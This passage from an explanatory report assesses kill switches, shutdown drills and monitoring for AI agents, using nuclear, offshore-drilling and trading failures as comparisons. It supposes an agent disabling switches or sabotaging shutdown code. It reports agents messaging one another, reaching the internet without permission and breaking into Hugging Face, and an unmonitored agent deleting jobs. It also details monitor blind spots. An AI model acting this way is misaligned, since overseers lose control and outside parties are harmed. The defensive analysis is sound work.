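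A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several safeguards at once. Suppose that each of two switches fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on the same demand with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or once in a million. If 5% of each switch's failures come from a fault that disables both, the calculation changes:

**Chance that both fail = 0.05/1,000 + (0.95/1,000)² ≈ 1/20,000**

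The shared fault accounts for nearly all of the chance that both switches fail. Adding a third switch with the same weakness would hardly reduce that chance, but halving the fraction of failures that are shared would almost halve it. If the company needs its switch once a day, both switches would fail together about once in 55 years, compared with about once in 2,700 years if their failures were independent.

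The 5% is an assumption, and the real fraction can be higher. In its analysis of Salem, the NRC gave the first breaker a failure rate of 1.5 in 1,000 and assumed the second would fail in 19% of the cases where the first did. Both would then fail together about once in 3,500 demands, compared with about once in 440,000 if they failed independently at the same rate.

These figures also treat failures as accidents. An agent that disables one switch to avoid being stopped has the same reason to disable the other. If it can reach both, nearly all the relevant failures will affect both, and two switches are hardly better than one. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a stop would then fail about every three years. The company could not count on even that rate, because it doesn't account for an agent trying to break the switch.

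*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, summarises Sha's finding that dividing a development budget among different versions can raise or lower reliability. A simple, reliable core that maintains the critical functions matters more. The company should therefore choose a second switch that is simple as well as different, rather than pay another team to write a second complicated shutdown program.

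### Shared parts in a hosted service

The company has a stop button in its control panel and a script that revokes an agent's credentials. Staff sign in to both through the same login system, so neither works if that system goes down or if an agent with administrative access locks the staff's accounts. An emergency account that does not depend on the login system, with its key kept in a safe, would remove this weakness.

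Both switches also send their commands over the network the agents use. If a runaway agent floods that network with traffic, the commands may arrive late or not at all. A separate network for emergency commands costs more, and it helps only if the agents' servers cannot change its settings.

Cloud control software decides which programs run on which servers, and it restarts programs that stop. If it freezes, the company may be unable to stop anything through it. If it is working but has not registered that staff stopped a program, it may restart that program. A company that rents its servers usually has no access to the power breakers, so it needs an agreement with the provider about who may order a power cut and how quickly someone will carry it out.

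The last shared part is the agent itself, if it writes software for the company. It may make the same mistake in the stop button, the credentials script and any tests it writes for them. A dangerous agent could do this on purpose. The company can easily avoid the problem because the switch is small enough for people to write and review. It can also bar the agent's account from changing the switch, just as the X-62A team left the safety trips alone while rewriting everything around them.

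Commercial products can have the same weakness. According to Axios, MuleSoft's kill switch can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. If all four options work by blocking credentials, a fault in the credential system would disable them all.

The relay deals with several of these problems because it cuts the power whenever the "keep running" signal disappears, for any reason. But this means an ordinary network fault lasting more than a minute shuts down healthy servers. Given what happened at Salem, it would also be sensible to give the relay a second mechanism that, when powered, opens it.

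### Four ways to stop a hosted model

| Method | Speed | Reach | Side effects | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software stop | Seconds, if the control software responds | Programs the company knows about on its own servers | Few, since it can stop a single run | In use |
| Network isolation | Seconds to minutes | All traffic to and from the isolated servers | Interrupts other customers on those servers, but keeps the logs | Available now |
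| Power cut | Seconds, once someone opens the right breaker | Everything running on those servers | Stops all work there and may destroy logs | Available now |
| Chip licence | Up to the time left on the licence | Any copy of the model on licensed chips, wherever they are | A failure of the licensing service stops honest users too | Proposed |

The company should base the order in which it uses these methods on their side effects. It can start with the software stop, isolate the server if the run has not ended after 30 seconds, and cut the power if isolation fails. Isolation leaves the agent running but prevents it from sending further commands to the outside world, and staff can examine what it was doing. Cutting the power works only if the cut is made between the servers and the data centre's batteries and generators, since these keep the servers running when outside power fails. None of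 the four methods cancels an order that a bank has already accepted.

Cutting the power is much less useful once a model has spread. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI that exists only in data centres, but they do not know whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. They suggest investigating measures such as switching off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Either would also disrupt hospitals and homes, so these measures are poor substitutes for keeping the model contained.

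Chip licences would help where the hardware's owner cannot or will not act. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips run only with valid authorisation. It says that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues give both chip-based and software controls their lowest grade for readiness, which means that not even working prototypes exist, and give data-centre controls their highest. But these ratings concern governments supervising AI developers who may resist. A company that wants to stop its own agents is in a much easier position.

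In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) were somewhat more hopeful about one design, in which a secure processor monitors an existing chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought engineers could probably design and test it in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use. They also noted that if a chip reports its own location, anyone who extracts its secret key can fake the report.

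Licences also have a timing problem. If the monitor and the staff have used 50 of the company's 60 minutes, a licence must expire within ten minutes to stop the run in time. Every chip would then have to renew its licence at least 144 times a day, and a ten-minute failure of the licensing service would stop them all. A licence that lasts a week avoids this but could expire much too late in an emergency. Licences therefore look more useful against stolen copies of a model than as the company's everyday switch.

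### Why an agent's boundary is hard to draw

Stopping the agent is simpler than deciding automatically when to stop it. Singletary and colleagues describe the state of their aircraft with eight numbers, including altitude and roll angle, and instruments can measure how far the aircraft is from a limit. The state of the company's agent includes its customers' databases, the orders waiting at their banks and what people have already read in its letters. Even with a complete record of this state, the company would need an exact definition of harm to calculate how close the agent was to causing it.

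A Simplex boundary also relies on inertia. The truck cannot cover 40 metres in a tenth of a second, so there is always time to brake. An agent can go from harmless actions to irreversible damage with one command, and the command that deletes a test database may differ by one word from the command that deletes the real one. There may also be no safe state to return to, since some actions, such as sending a letter to a customer, cannot be undone.

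The company can still draw a boundary around particular actions. Sha mentions hospital pumps that let patients give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify how a patient will behave, so the pump must be safe whatever the patient does, and a dose limit achieves much of this. Similarly, capping an agent's payments at $50,000 a day bounds the loss whatever the agent writes. A delay before the bank makes a payment also creates a boundary, because staff can tell from a clock how long they have left to cancel, without having to understand the agent.

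The sorting example works for code when someone can define a correct result exactly. A small checker can then test every result and fall back on a slower program when the agent's code gets one wrong. Most of the code that companies want has no such definition. A company can instead confine that code to a sandbox with no network connection. The boundary is then that no data leaves the sandbox, and staff can return to a safe state by deleting it. This protection ends when the company installs the code on its own systems, which it must eventually do for the code to be useful.

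## Testing the switch and putting a number on it

The company's relay may go unused for years, because staff cut the power only when a software stop and network isolation have both failed. Customers report a broken server within minutes, but if the relay jams closed, the servers run as usual and the fault stays hidden until someone tests the relay or needs it. The chance that the relay fails in an emergency therefore depends partly on how often people test it.

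### Hidden faults and test intervals

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels by their probability of failure on demand. The last column of the table uses the rule of three to show how many independent tests without a failure would support the upper limit of each level.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean tests needed |
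|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

These ranges apply to devices needed at most once a year. For devices used more often, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. It also has requirements for design and documentation, so a device cannot qualify for its level on a good test record alone.

Engineers can estimate the probability from two numbers:

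**Average failure probability = (rate of hidden failures × time between tests) / 2**

The formula divides by two because a fault can arise at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Suppose the relay develops 0.1 hidden failures a year, or one in ten years. With yearly tests, the formula gives 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. With monthly tests, it gives 0.1 × 1/12 / 2, or about 0.4%. More frequent testing alone moves the relay from the level 1 range to the level 2 range.

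The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and that staff repair it at once. If the monthly test instead misses a tenth of the faults, those faults remain until the company replaces the relay after five years. They arise at a rate of 0.01 a year and stay hidden for two and a half years on average, so they add 2.5 percentage points. The total is about 2.9%, seven times what the simple formula gives. Testing every week would lower it only to 2.6%. Once tests are fairly frequent, making them more thorough helps more than running them more often.

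Testing can also do harm. It wears out mechanical parts, and a technician may leave something disconnected afterwards. If each test puts the relay out of service for an hour while the agents keep working, the relay would be unavailable 4% of the time with daily tests.

The company's software stop is different because staff use it about once a day. If somebody checks that it worked each time, a fault stays hidden for a day at most. At 0.1 faults a year, the software stop would fail about once in ten years, or once in 3,650 demands.

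Software doesn't wear out, though, and its faults mostly come from changes. If the company updates its systems 50 times a year and one update in 500 breaks the switch, that is again 0.1 faults a year. Testing the switch after every update, before customers use the new version, would catch most of these faults immediately instead of leaving them until the next scheduled test.

### The record of reactor shutdown systems

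Few kill switches have as much evidence behind them as the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) examined these systems in American reactors built by Westinghouse in *Reliability Study*, using records from 1984 to 1995. They checked about 15,000 events for relevance. They worked out how often each component had been needed by combining the plants' histories of real shutdowns with how often staff tested the parts.

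They then used a fault tree, a diagram of all the combinations of component failures that would prevent a shutdown. The company could draw a small one for its relay. Suppose the relay has two opening mechanisms that fail together once in 20,000 demands, and the control desk fails to withdraw its "keep running" signal once in 10,000. Either event prevents a shutdown, so the total chance of failure is about 1.5 in 10,000. Two thirds of that comes from the control desk, so adding another opening mechanism could reduce the total by at most a third. The company can learn this by testing the parts separately, without waiting for the whole switch to fail.

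Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* gives an average failure probability of 0.0022% for one common Westinghouse design using this method, or one failure in about 45,000 demands. The uncertainty range is about 0.0006% to 0.0057%. The average would fall within level 4. Confirming such a figure by testing whole systems would take about 136,000 shutdowns without a failure.

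About 95% of the estimated failure probability came from common-cause failures. Almost half came from a pair of circuit cards that pass the shutdown signal to the breakers. At one plant in 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards, and staff discovered the fault before the reactor returned to power. In most earlier estimates, the breakers were the main weakness, as they had been at Salem. After changes to the breakers and their maintenance in the 1980s, the breakers contributed only 7.4%. Without component records, engineers might have spent money on improving the breakers instead of the cards.

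The average falls to 0.00055%, or one failure in about 180,000 demands, if the calculation includes manual shutdown by the operators. The manual signal bypasses the two cards, so it still works when they fail.

These are estimates for a fault tree, which contains only the failures that its designers thought of. But the component records behind it are strong because ordinary reactor shutdowns use the same breakers and control rods as emergency ones, so even a shutdown with a minor cause tests them realistically.

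### The record of deepwater blowout preventers

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and steel rams on top of an oil well, meant to seal the well if oil and gas start to escape. In June 2010 the New York Times reported on a confidential 2009 study by the Norwegian risk-management company Det Norske Veritas (DNV). DNV found 11 cases in which crews on deepwater rigs lost control of a well and activated the blowout preventer. In five of them, the preventer did not bring the well under control.

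That is a failure rate of 45%, about 20,000 times the estimate for the reactors. With only 11 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 77%, but even 17% would be too high for level 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the oil industry because it counts only emergencies in which the crew had already lost control, and leaves out occasions when a crew closed the preventer early and nothing more happened. It is still useful, because people buy the device for emergencies.

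A Norwegian guideline sets a much stricter target. According to *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), an investigation by the US government's Chemical Safety Board, it requires level 2 for sealing a well around a drill pipe and for sealing a well with no pipe in it. The requirement covers only what happens after the operator presses the button, so it leaves out delays in noticing the trouble. The guideline sets no level for the hardest task, cutting through a pipe and then sealing the well.

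Accident records are also a poor source for judging backup controls. Midé Technology Corporation's *Deep Water Drilling Risk Reduction Assessment* (2010) searched a database of 573 blowouts going back to 1955. Only one entry described a well with an acoustic backup, which sends the closing command through the water as sound. That backup failed after the rig lost power. The database had no case of an underwater robot activating a preventer as a backup, and no details on control system reliability.

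Counting faults can overstate how often a safety device fails when it is needed. POGO's *Years After Deepwater Horizon, Drilling Safety Breakdowns Put Offshore Workers at Risk* reports that 18 of the 25 rig operators in the Gulf of Mexico recorded 1,129 equipment failures in blowout preventers in 2017. Faults were therefore common, but a crew may find and repair a fault before anyone needs the part. Calculating how often preventers fail when needed would require the number of emergencies and how many of them the preventer failed to control.

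### What happened at the Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. The well released more than 200 million gallons of oil, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill* (2011).

The rig's blowout preventer had a "deadman" system. If an explosion cut off power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig, the system would close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Either of two control units on the sea floor, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could trigger it, and this redundancy was supposed to make the system more reliable.

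The Chemical Safety Board found faults in both pods. Missing or disconnected wires in the blue pod falsely signalled that the rig had lost power and communications. The pod therefore kept checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure and drained its battery before the accident. Transocean, the rig's owner, argued that the battery ran down after the system had fired, but the Board rejected this.

The yellow pod had a valve with two electric coils that should have opened it together. Someone had wired them so that they worked against each other, which would normally have kept the valve shut. But the battery for one coil was probably flat too, which let the other coil open the valve. The Board therefore concluded that the ram probably did begin to close on the night of the accident.

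The ram did not seal the well. Shortly before the explosion, the crew had closed another part of the preventer around the drill pipe. This stopped the flow for a few minutes but left the pressure inside the pipe much higher than the pressure outside. The Board calculated that this difference could have bent the pipe sideways, so that part of it lay beyond the reach of the blades. The ram punctured the pipe instead of cutting it, and the well began to flow again.

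Earlier investigators had proposed other reasons for the bent pipe, and the Board's explanation depends on a computer model because nobody could observe the pipe. The Board and the earlier investigators agree that the pipe was off-centre when the ram closed on it.

### Why the tests had missed the faults

The rig's crew tested the preventer regularly, but mostly the parts needed for everyday drilling. US rules did not require this type of rig to have a deadman system, let alone require the crew to test one. A 2003 study for the US regulator had warned that, for a deadman system, "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed".

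The blind shear ram had a weekly test, but the crew could pass it by closing the ram at low pressure. The deadman system closed the ram at high pressure, through the wrongly connected valve, and US rules did not require a test of that high-pressure closure. Crews also test the ram without a pipe in it, because cutting pipe can damage the blades, so passing is good evidence only that the ram can close on an empty hole.

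Even a test of the whole deadman system could have missed the faults, because the ram closes if either pod works, and the crew would not notice that the other was dead. Each pod contained two electronic modules, and a crew would have had to test all four separately. The manufacturer's factory test did this, and the Board concluded that neither wiring fault could have passed it. The test in Transocean's written instructions for rebuilt valves would also have revealed the wrong connection, but the Board found no record of this test being done on this valve.

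After the accident, investigators ran tests using a switch that supplied power to either one coil or both. They later discovered that it did the reverse of what they expected, and had to reinterpret some of their results. In the first test of the yellow pod's deadman sequence, the ram closed late, probably because the battery that had prevented it from closing ran out during the test. The sequence worked without delay in later tests. Anyone who looked only at the final results would have concluded that the pod worked properly.

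A single success can mislead in the same way. For most of the drilling, the rig used pipe thicker than the manufacturer said the ram could reliably cut. The ram had cut such a pipe once, in 2003. By the same calculation as the rule of three, one successful trial rules out only failure rates above 95%.

gCaptain reported that later rules required more testing of blowout preventers, but not on bent or off-centre pipe. An engineering study for the US government recommended testing them in the changing conditions of a real blowout, according to E&P's *Deepwater Horizon Disaster Could Drive BOP Redesign*. Such tests are expensive because they may destroy the equipment, but repeating easier tests provides no evidence about whether it would work in a real blowout.

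### What a drill has to reproduce

The company can stop a test agent thousands of times without breaking anything, so it has less excuse than the oil industry for unrealistic tests. The easiest test is to stop an idle agent at a quiet time while everyone is watching, but the results would support a low failure rate only under those conditions.

Some drills should run at the busiest hour, when a stop command may have to wait behind other traffic. Others should begin with something broken, such as the login system or one of the control servers. All drills should be unannounced, and some should happen at night, with staff given incomplete information. The agent should be in the middle of its work, with a job scheduled for later, a second agent running, and an order waiting at a bank.

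The company also needs to drill its methods in sequence, because using one can change how the next behaves. At Macondo, sealing the well around the pipe may have bent the pipe that the ram later had to cut. The company plans to isolate a server from the network before cutting its power. If the relay's "keep running" signal travels over that network, isolating the server will also stop the signal, and the relay will cut the power a minute later. Staff would lose the time they wanted for examining the agent, and might lose its logs. Testing isolation and the relay separately would not reveal this problem, because both tests would succeed.

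If the company considers these conditions as high or low traffic, intact or damaged controls, day or night, and a simple or complicated run, there are 16 combinations. With 300 clean drills spread evenly, each combination gets about 19. The overall failure rate is then below 1% if real demands have the same mix of conditions, but the upper bound for any one combination is about 15%. If dangerous runs usually occur when traffic is high and controls are damaged, the company should concentrate its drills there.

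To test the switch against a system that resists it, engineers can write a program that ignores the controlled stop, starts copies of itself and tries to restart after each shutdown. The program doesn't have to be an AI model. The test covers only the tricks the engineers thought of, and a capable agent might find others.

### Checking that everything has stopped

After a stop, somebody has to check whether the work has ended. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a design for organisations that test advanced agents, and most of it would also suit the company. In this design, a shutdown controller uses a record of everything each agent has started or delegated. It cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules and withdraws access rights. It also has to remove saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work.

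The order of these steps matters. An agent may have set up a program that starts a task if the agent stops sending it a regular signal. Stopping the agent would then trigger the task, so the controller has to disable that program first. If the agent provides a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

An independent verifier then looks for running processes, waiting tasks and remaining access rights. This is much easier than understanding what the agent was trying to do, since a process is either running or not. The agents and the software that carried out the shutdown must not be able to change the verifier's criteria or records. In an emergency, the check comes after the stop so that it does not delay the shutdown. Lu wants a new check whenever the relevant configuration changes.

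Lu describes a design but reports no trials of it. Its main weakness is the record of what each agent started. If an agent launches a program that never enters the record, the controller will not stop it, and a verifier that relies on the same record will not look for it. The company's verifier should therefore make its own list of everything running on the servers and query the bank and other services directly. Staff can test the verifier by occasionally leaving a harmless program running. If the verifier misses it, the earlier clean drills lose much of their value as evidence.

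The following timetable, which starts at the first visible sign of danger, shows how one drill might go.

| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A test agent orders a $1 payment to an unfamiliar account, which the company secretly owns |
| 5 | The agent obtains a key to a customer database, valid for one hour, and schedules a job for midnight |
| 18 | The monitor raises the alarm |
| 41 | Staff order a stop and allow 30 seconds for a controlled one |
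| 42 | The software stop ends the agent |
| 46 | Staff cancel the payment and the midnight job |
| 50 | The verifier finds no running programs or waiting tasks, but the database still accepts the key |
| 65 | The key expires |

This drill is a failure, although the agent stopped with 18 minutes to spare. Another program with a copy of the key could have done damage until minute 65. The company can issue keys that expire after five minutes, or have the database check every key before accepting it. Either change would require new drills.

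### How much 300 clean drills support

By the rule of three, 300 realistic drills without a failure put the switch's failure rate below 1%, the upper limit of level 2. If the switch fails in one of the 300 drills, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the company would need about 475 drills in total, with only that one failure, to get back to 1%. The company cannot repair the fault and delete the failure from its record, because the repaired switch is a new version that needs its own evidence.

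Frequent updates cause the same difficulty. At one drill a day, 300 drills take ten months. If the company changes the switch every month, each version gets about 30 drills, which support a bound no tighter than 10%. This is another reason to keep the switch simple and avoid changing it.

A program could test the technical part by starting and stopping a harmless run every ten minutes, on a different server each time. It would complete 300 drills in just over two days and could repeat them after every update. But these drills don't test the staff. A full drill takes up to an hour of several people's time, so the company might hold one a week. After a year without a failure, the bound for the whole chain, from first sign to verified stop, would still be about 6%. The company should publish the two figures separately, since the better one doesn't measure how reliably the staff respond.

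### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two models at short notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The Commerce Department issued the order as an export control directive, according to Lieu's *AI is already too powerful* (2026).

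Lieu writes that the government had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which a few minor, already known vulnerabilities were found, which other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding but complied.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, wherever they were. Anthropic could not distinguish American users from others, according to Mondaq, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models remained available. Lieu complains that the government had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with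 worldwide effects. Anthropic's technology also lacked a more selective way to restrict access, and regular drills of partial shutdowns might have revealed this earlier.

This was a real demand on a kill switch, and Anthropic announced on the same day that it was removing access. That is evidence that a company can withdraw a model from a very large number of customers even when it disagrees with the reason, but it is much weaker evidence about speed. The statement gives the time the order arrived but not when the last customer lost access, so nobody can compare the time taken with a limit such as 60 minutes. Anthropic promised to restore access as soon as possible but gave no date.

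The models were not trying to stay on, and their operators did not need to catch a particular dangerous run. Withdrawing a model from customers also leaves its weights in place and does not stop programs its agents have already started on customers' computers. The statement mentions no check for such programs. To learn more from the next suspension, outsiders would need to know when the last request ended, which keys and scheduled jobs remained active afterwards, and who looked for them.

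## Noticing trouble in time to use the switch

In June, Anthropic knew when to withdraw its two models because the government ordered it to, but the invented company has to work out for itself when to use its switch. If its agent orders a fraudulent payment and nobody notices until the bank statement arrives, even a perfect relay would not have helped.

Three numbers describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of dangerous runs it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. The delay is the time between the first visible sign of danger and the alarm.

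Improving one of these numbers often makes another worse. Many monitors give each run a score and raise an alarm above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous runs but also flags more harmless ones. Waiting for a second suspicious action avoids some false alarms but uses up part of the company's 60 minutes. A detection rate means little on its own, because a monitor that immediately flags every run has a detection rate of 100%.

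### Eight real alarms in a thousand

Suppose 10 of the company's 1,000,000 daily runs are dangerous, ten times as many as assumed so far. The monitor flags 80% of dangerous runs and 0.1% of harmless ones, so it raises 8 real alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a 0.1% error rate on harmless runs produces far more false alarms than real ones.

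If a person needs 10 minutes to check each alarm, each day's 1,008 alarms take 168 hours to check. The table shows how three changes would affect that total. The second monitor in the last row is assumed to pass on 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| Change to the monitor | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
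| None | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 168 |
| Detection rate raised to 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 168 |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7% | 18 |
| Second monitor checks each alarm | 7.2 | 50 | 13% | 10 |

A perfect detection rate barely reduces the reviewers' work. The second monitor removes most of that work but misses almost one real alarm a day, so the two monitors' combined detection rate is 72%.

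False alarms also cause delay. About 42 alarms arrive every hour, enough to keep seven people busy around the clock. If only six are on duty, they clear 36 an hour and the backlog grows by six. After ten hours, 60 alarms are waiting, and a new one waits 100 minutes before anyone reviews it. Even if the monitor flags a dangerous run within seconds, the company still misses its deadline.

Reviewers also become careless when almost every alarm is false. Someone who checks 48 alarms in a shift will see about two real ones a week. Anthropic describes this problem in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026. Anthropic's coding agent asks employees to approve certain commands before running them. The company thinks this check is weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious.

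### The completed chain

The company now has values for all three factors that determine the chance of a successful stop. The monitor detects 80% of dangerous runs in time, and staff decide in time on 90% of those. The switch works 99% of the time, the figure that 300 clean drills would support.

**Chance of a successful stop = 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.71**

29% of dangerous runs are not stopped. Out of 3,650 dangerous runs a year, the monitor misses 730, the staff fail to act in time on 292, and the switch fails on 26. A switch ten times as reliable would prevent about 24 of these failures and raise the chance of stopping a dangerous run by less than one percentage point. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% would prevent about 325.

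The monitor's 80% detection rate is an average over all dangerous runs, so a run that sends one rude letter counts as much as one that empties a bank account. If the worst runs are also the best hidden, the monitor may catch a much smaller share of them.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. This account follows the findings of the market regulator, the SEC, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

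In the days before, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and relied on a counter to stop when the order was complete. Knight moved that counter in 2005 without testing Power Peg again, so on the eighth server the function kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

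| Time on 1 August 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | Knight's systems begin sending staff automatic e-mails about an error, "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 | The market opens; 97 e-mails have gone out and nobody has acted on them |
| Soon after 9:30 | Senior staff see a large position building up in one account |
| Over about 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the orders continue |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop |

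The e-mails gave Knight almost an hour and a half of warning. But Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Anyone who did would also have needed to recognise the name of a function that had been out of use for nine years.

After the market opened, staff at Knight could see that something was wrong but could not tell what it was. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, did not show the limits for each account, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such incidents, so staff tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

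Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

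An automatic stop at that limit would probably have prevented nearly all of the loss. Knight knew how to build one, since one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies. Staff could also have stopped the router without understanding the fault and looked for the cause afterwards, though Knight would have lost some business.

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the dates in the table.

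| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents during training; others later reply |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, an internal team observes such access and the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; responders trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
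| 5 July | After an internal service fails, another alarm leads responders to a serious compromise; they take the service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
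| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and begins containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference with the model mainly responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a remaining version from the same family of models |

About eight days passed between the first break-in and the alarm that led OpenAI to discover it, and 14 days passed before the main model was completely off. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed before OpenAI did. The alarm on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders connected it with Hugging Face only the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own incident.

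At least at first, the monitoring worked better than the response. An alarm sounded two weeks before the break-in and responders found the right test, but staff let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The decision on 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight. Responders had a ready explanation for the alarm, because a hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking. An internal team had seen the agents' messages in May, but when OpenAI repaired its systems in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They therefore dealt with the technical weakness and let the tests resume.

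OpenAI has since set two time limits. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. For the most serious alarms, staff then have the 30 minutes described earlier to decide. If the invented company adopted both limits, they would use up its whole hour before anyone operated the switch. It would need to cut each to about 20 minutes to leave time to shut the system down and check that the shutdown had worked.

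The company also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI is judging its own system against an incident whose details it already knows, and a single incident cannot show how often the system misses danger or raises false alarms. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June.

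### What developers' monitors catch

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 gives detection rates for another Claude model that monitors employees' use of the company's coding agent. The monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks that were meant to be subtle, all 37 simple attacks supplied by Britain's AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 attacks from another outside group. It also flagged all five real records that researchers had edited to include harmful actions.

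These are good results, but some of the samples are small. By the rule of three, 37 successes out of 37 are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 8%. With only five out of five, the miss rate could be as high as 45%. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the original report of 11 February and a revised version of 3 March, and expected the public version to change.

Press figures look much worse than the results of the four tests above. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. It also reports that, of 40 specially designed attacks, half were never caught in ten attempts and only eight were caught every time. These figures do not match the four tests, so they probably come from a different one.

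The 50% is the share of attacks that the monitor caught at least once in ten tries, which is higher than the single-attempt detection rate the company needs for its calculation. If 20 attacks were never caught and eight always were, the remaining 12 were caught between one and nine times out of ten, so the average chance of catching an attack in a single attempt was between 23% and 47%. With a detection rate of 35%, the company's chance of a successful stop would fall from 71% to 31%.

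Even the better figures describe only the first step in Anthropic's process. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records. Anthropic had not tested the second model, so the share of attacks that would have reached a person is unknown.

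Checking only some actions can still catch a harmful one that didn't trigger a check, because the monitor also reads what the agent did earlier in the run. Suppose each action has a 10% chance of triggering a check. If the agent takes nine more actions after a harmful one, the chance that at least one of the ten triggers a check is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the harmful action is the last, the chance is only 10%. Because the monitor reads actions after they happen, it is better suited to finding repeated bad behaviour than to stopping a run within the hour.

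By August, monitoring coverage varied widely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of a 186-page document on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a monitor that checked 25% of high-impact actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If each request has a 0.2% chance of being checked, the monitor has an 18% chance of checking at least one request in a run of 100.

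Some activity was not monitored. In one case an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to check this against. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, cites the company's own account that the earliest of several failures similar to OpenAI's happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

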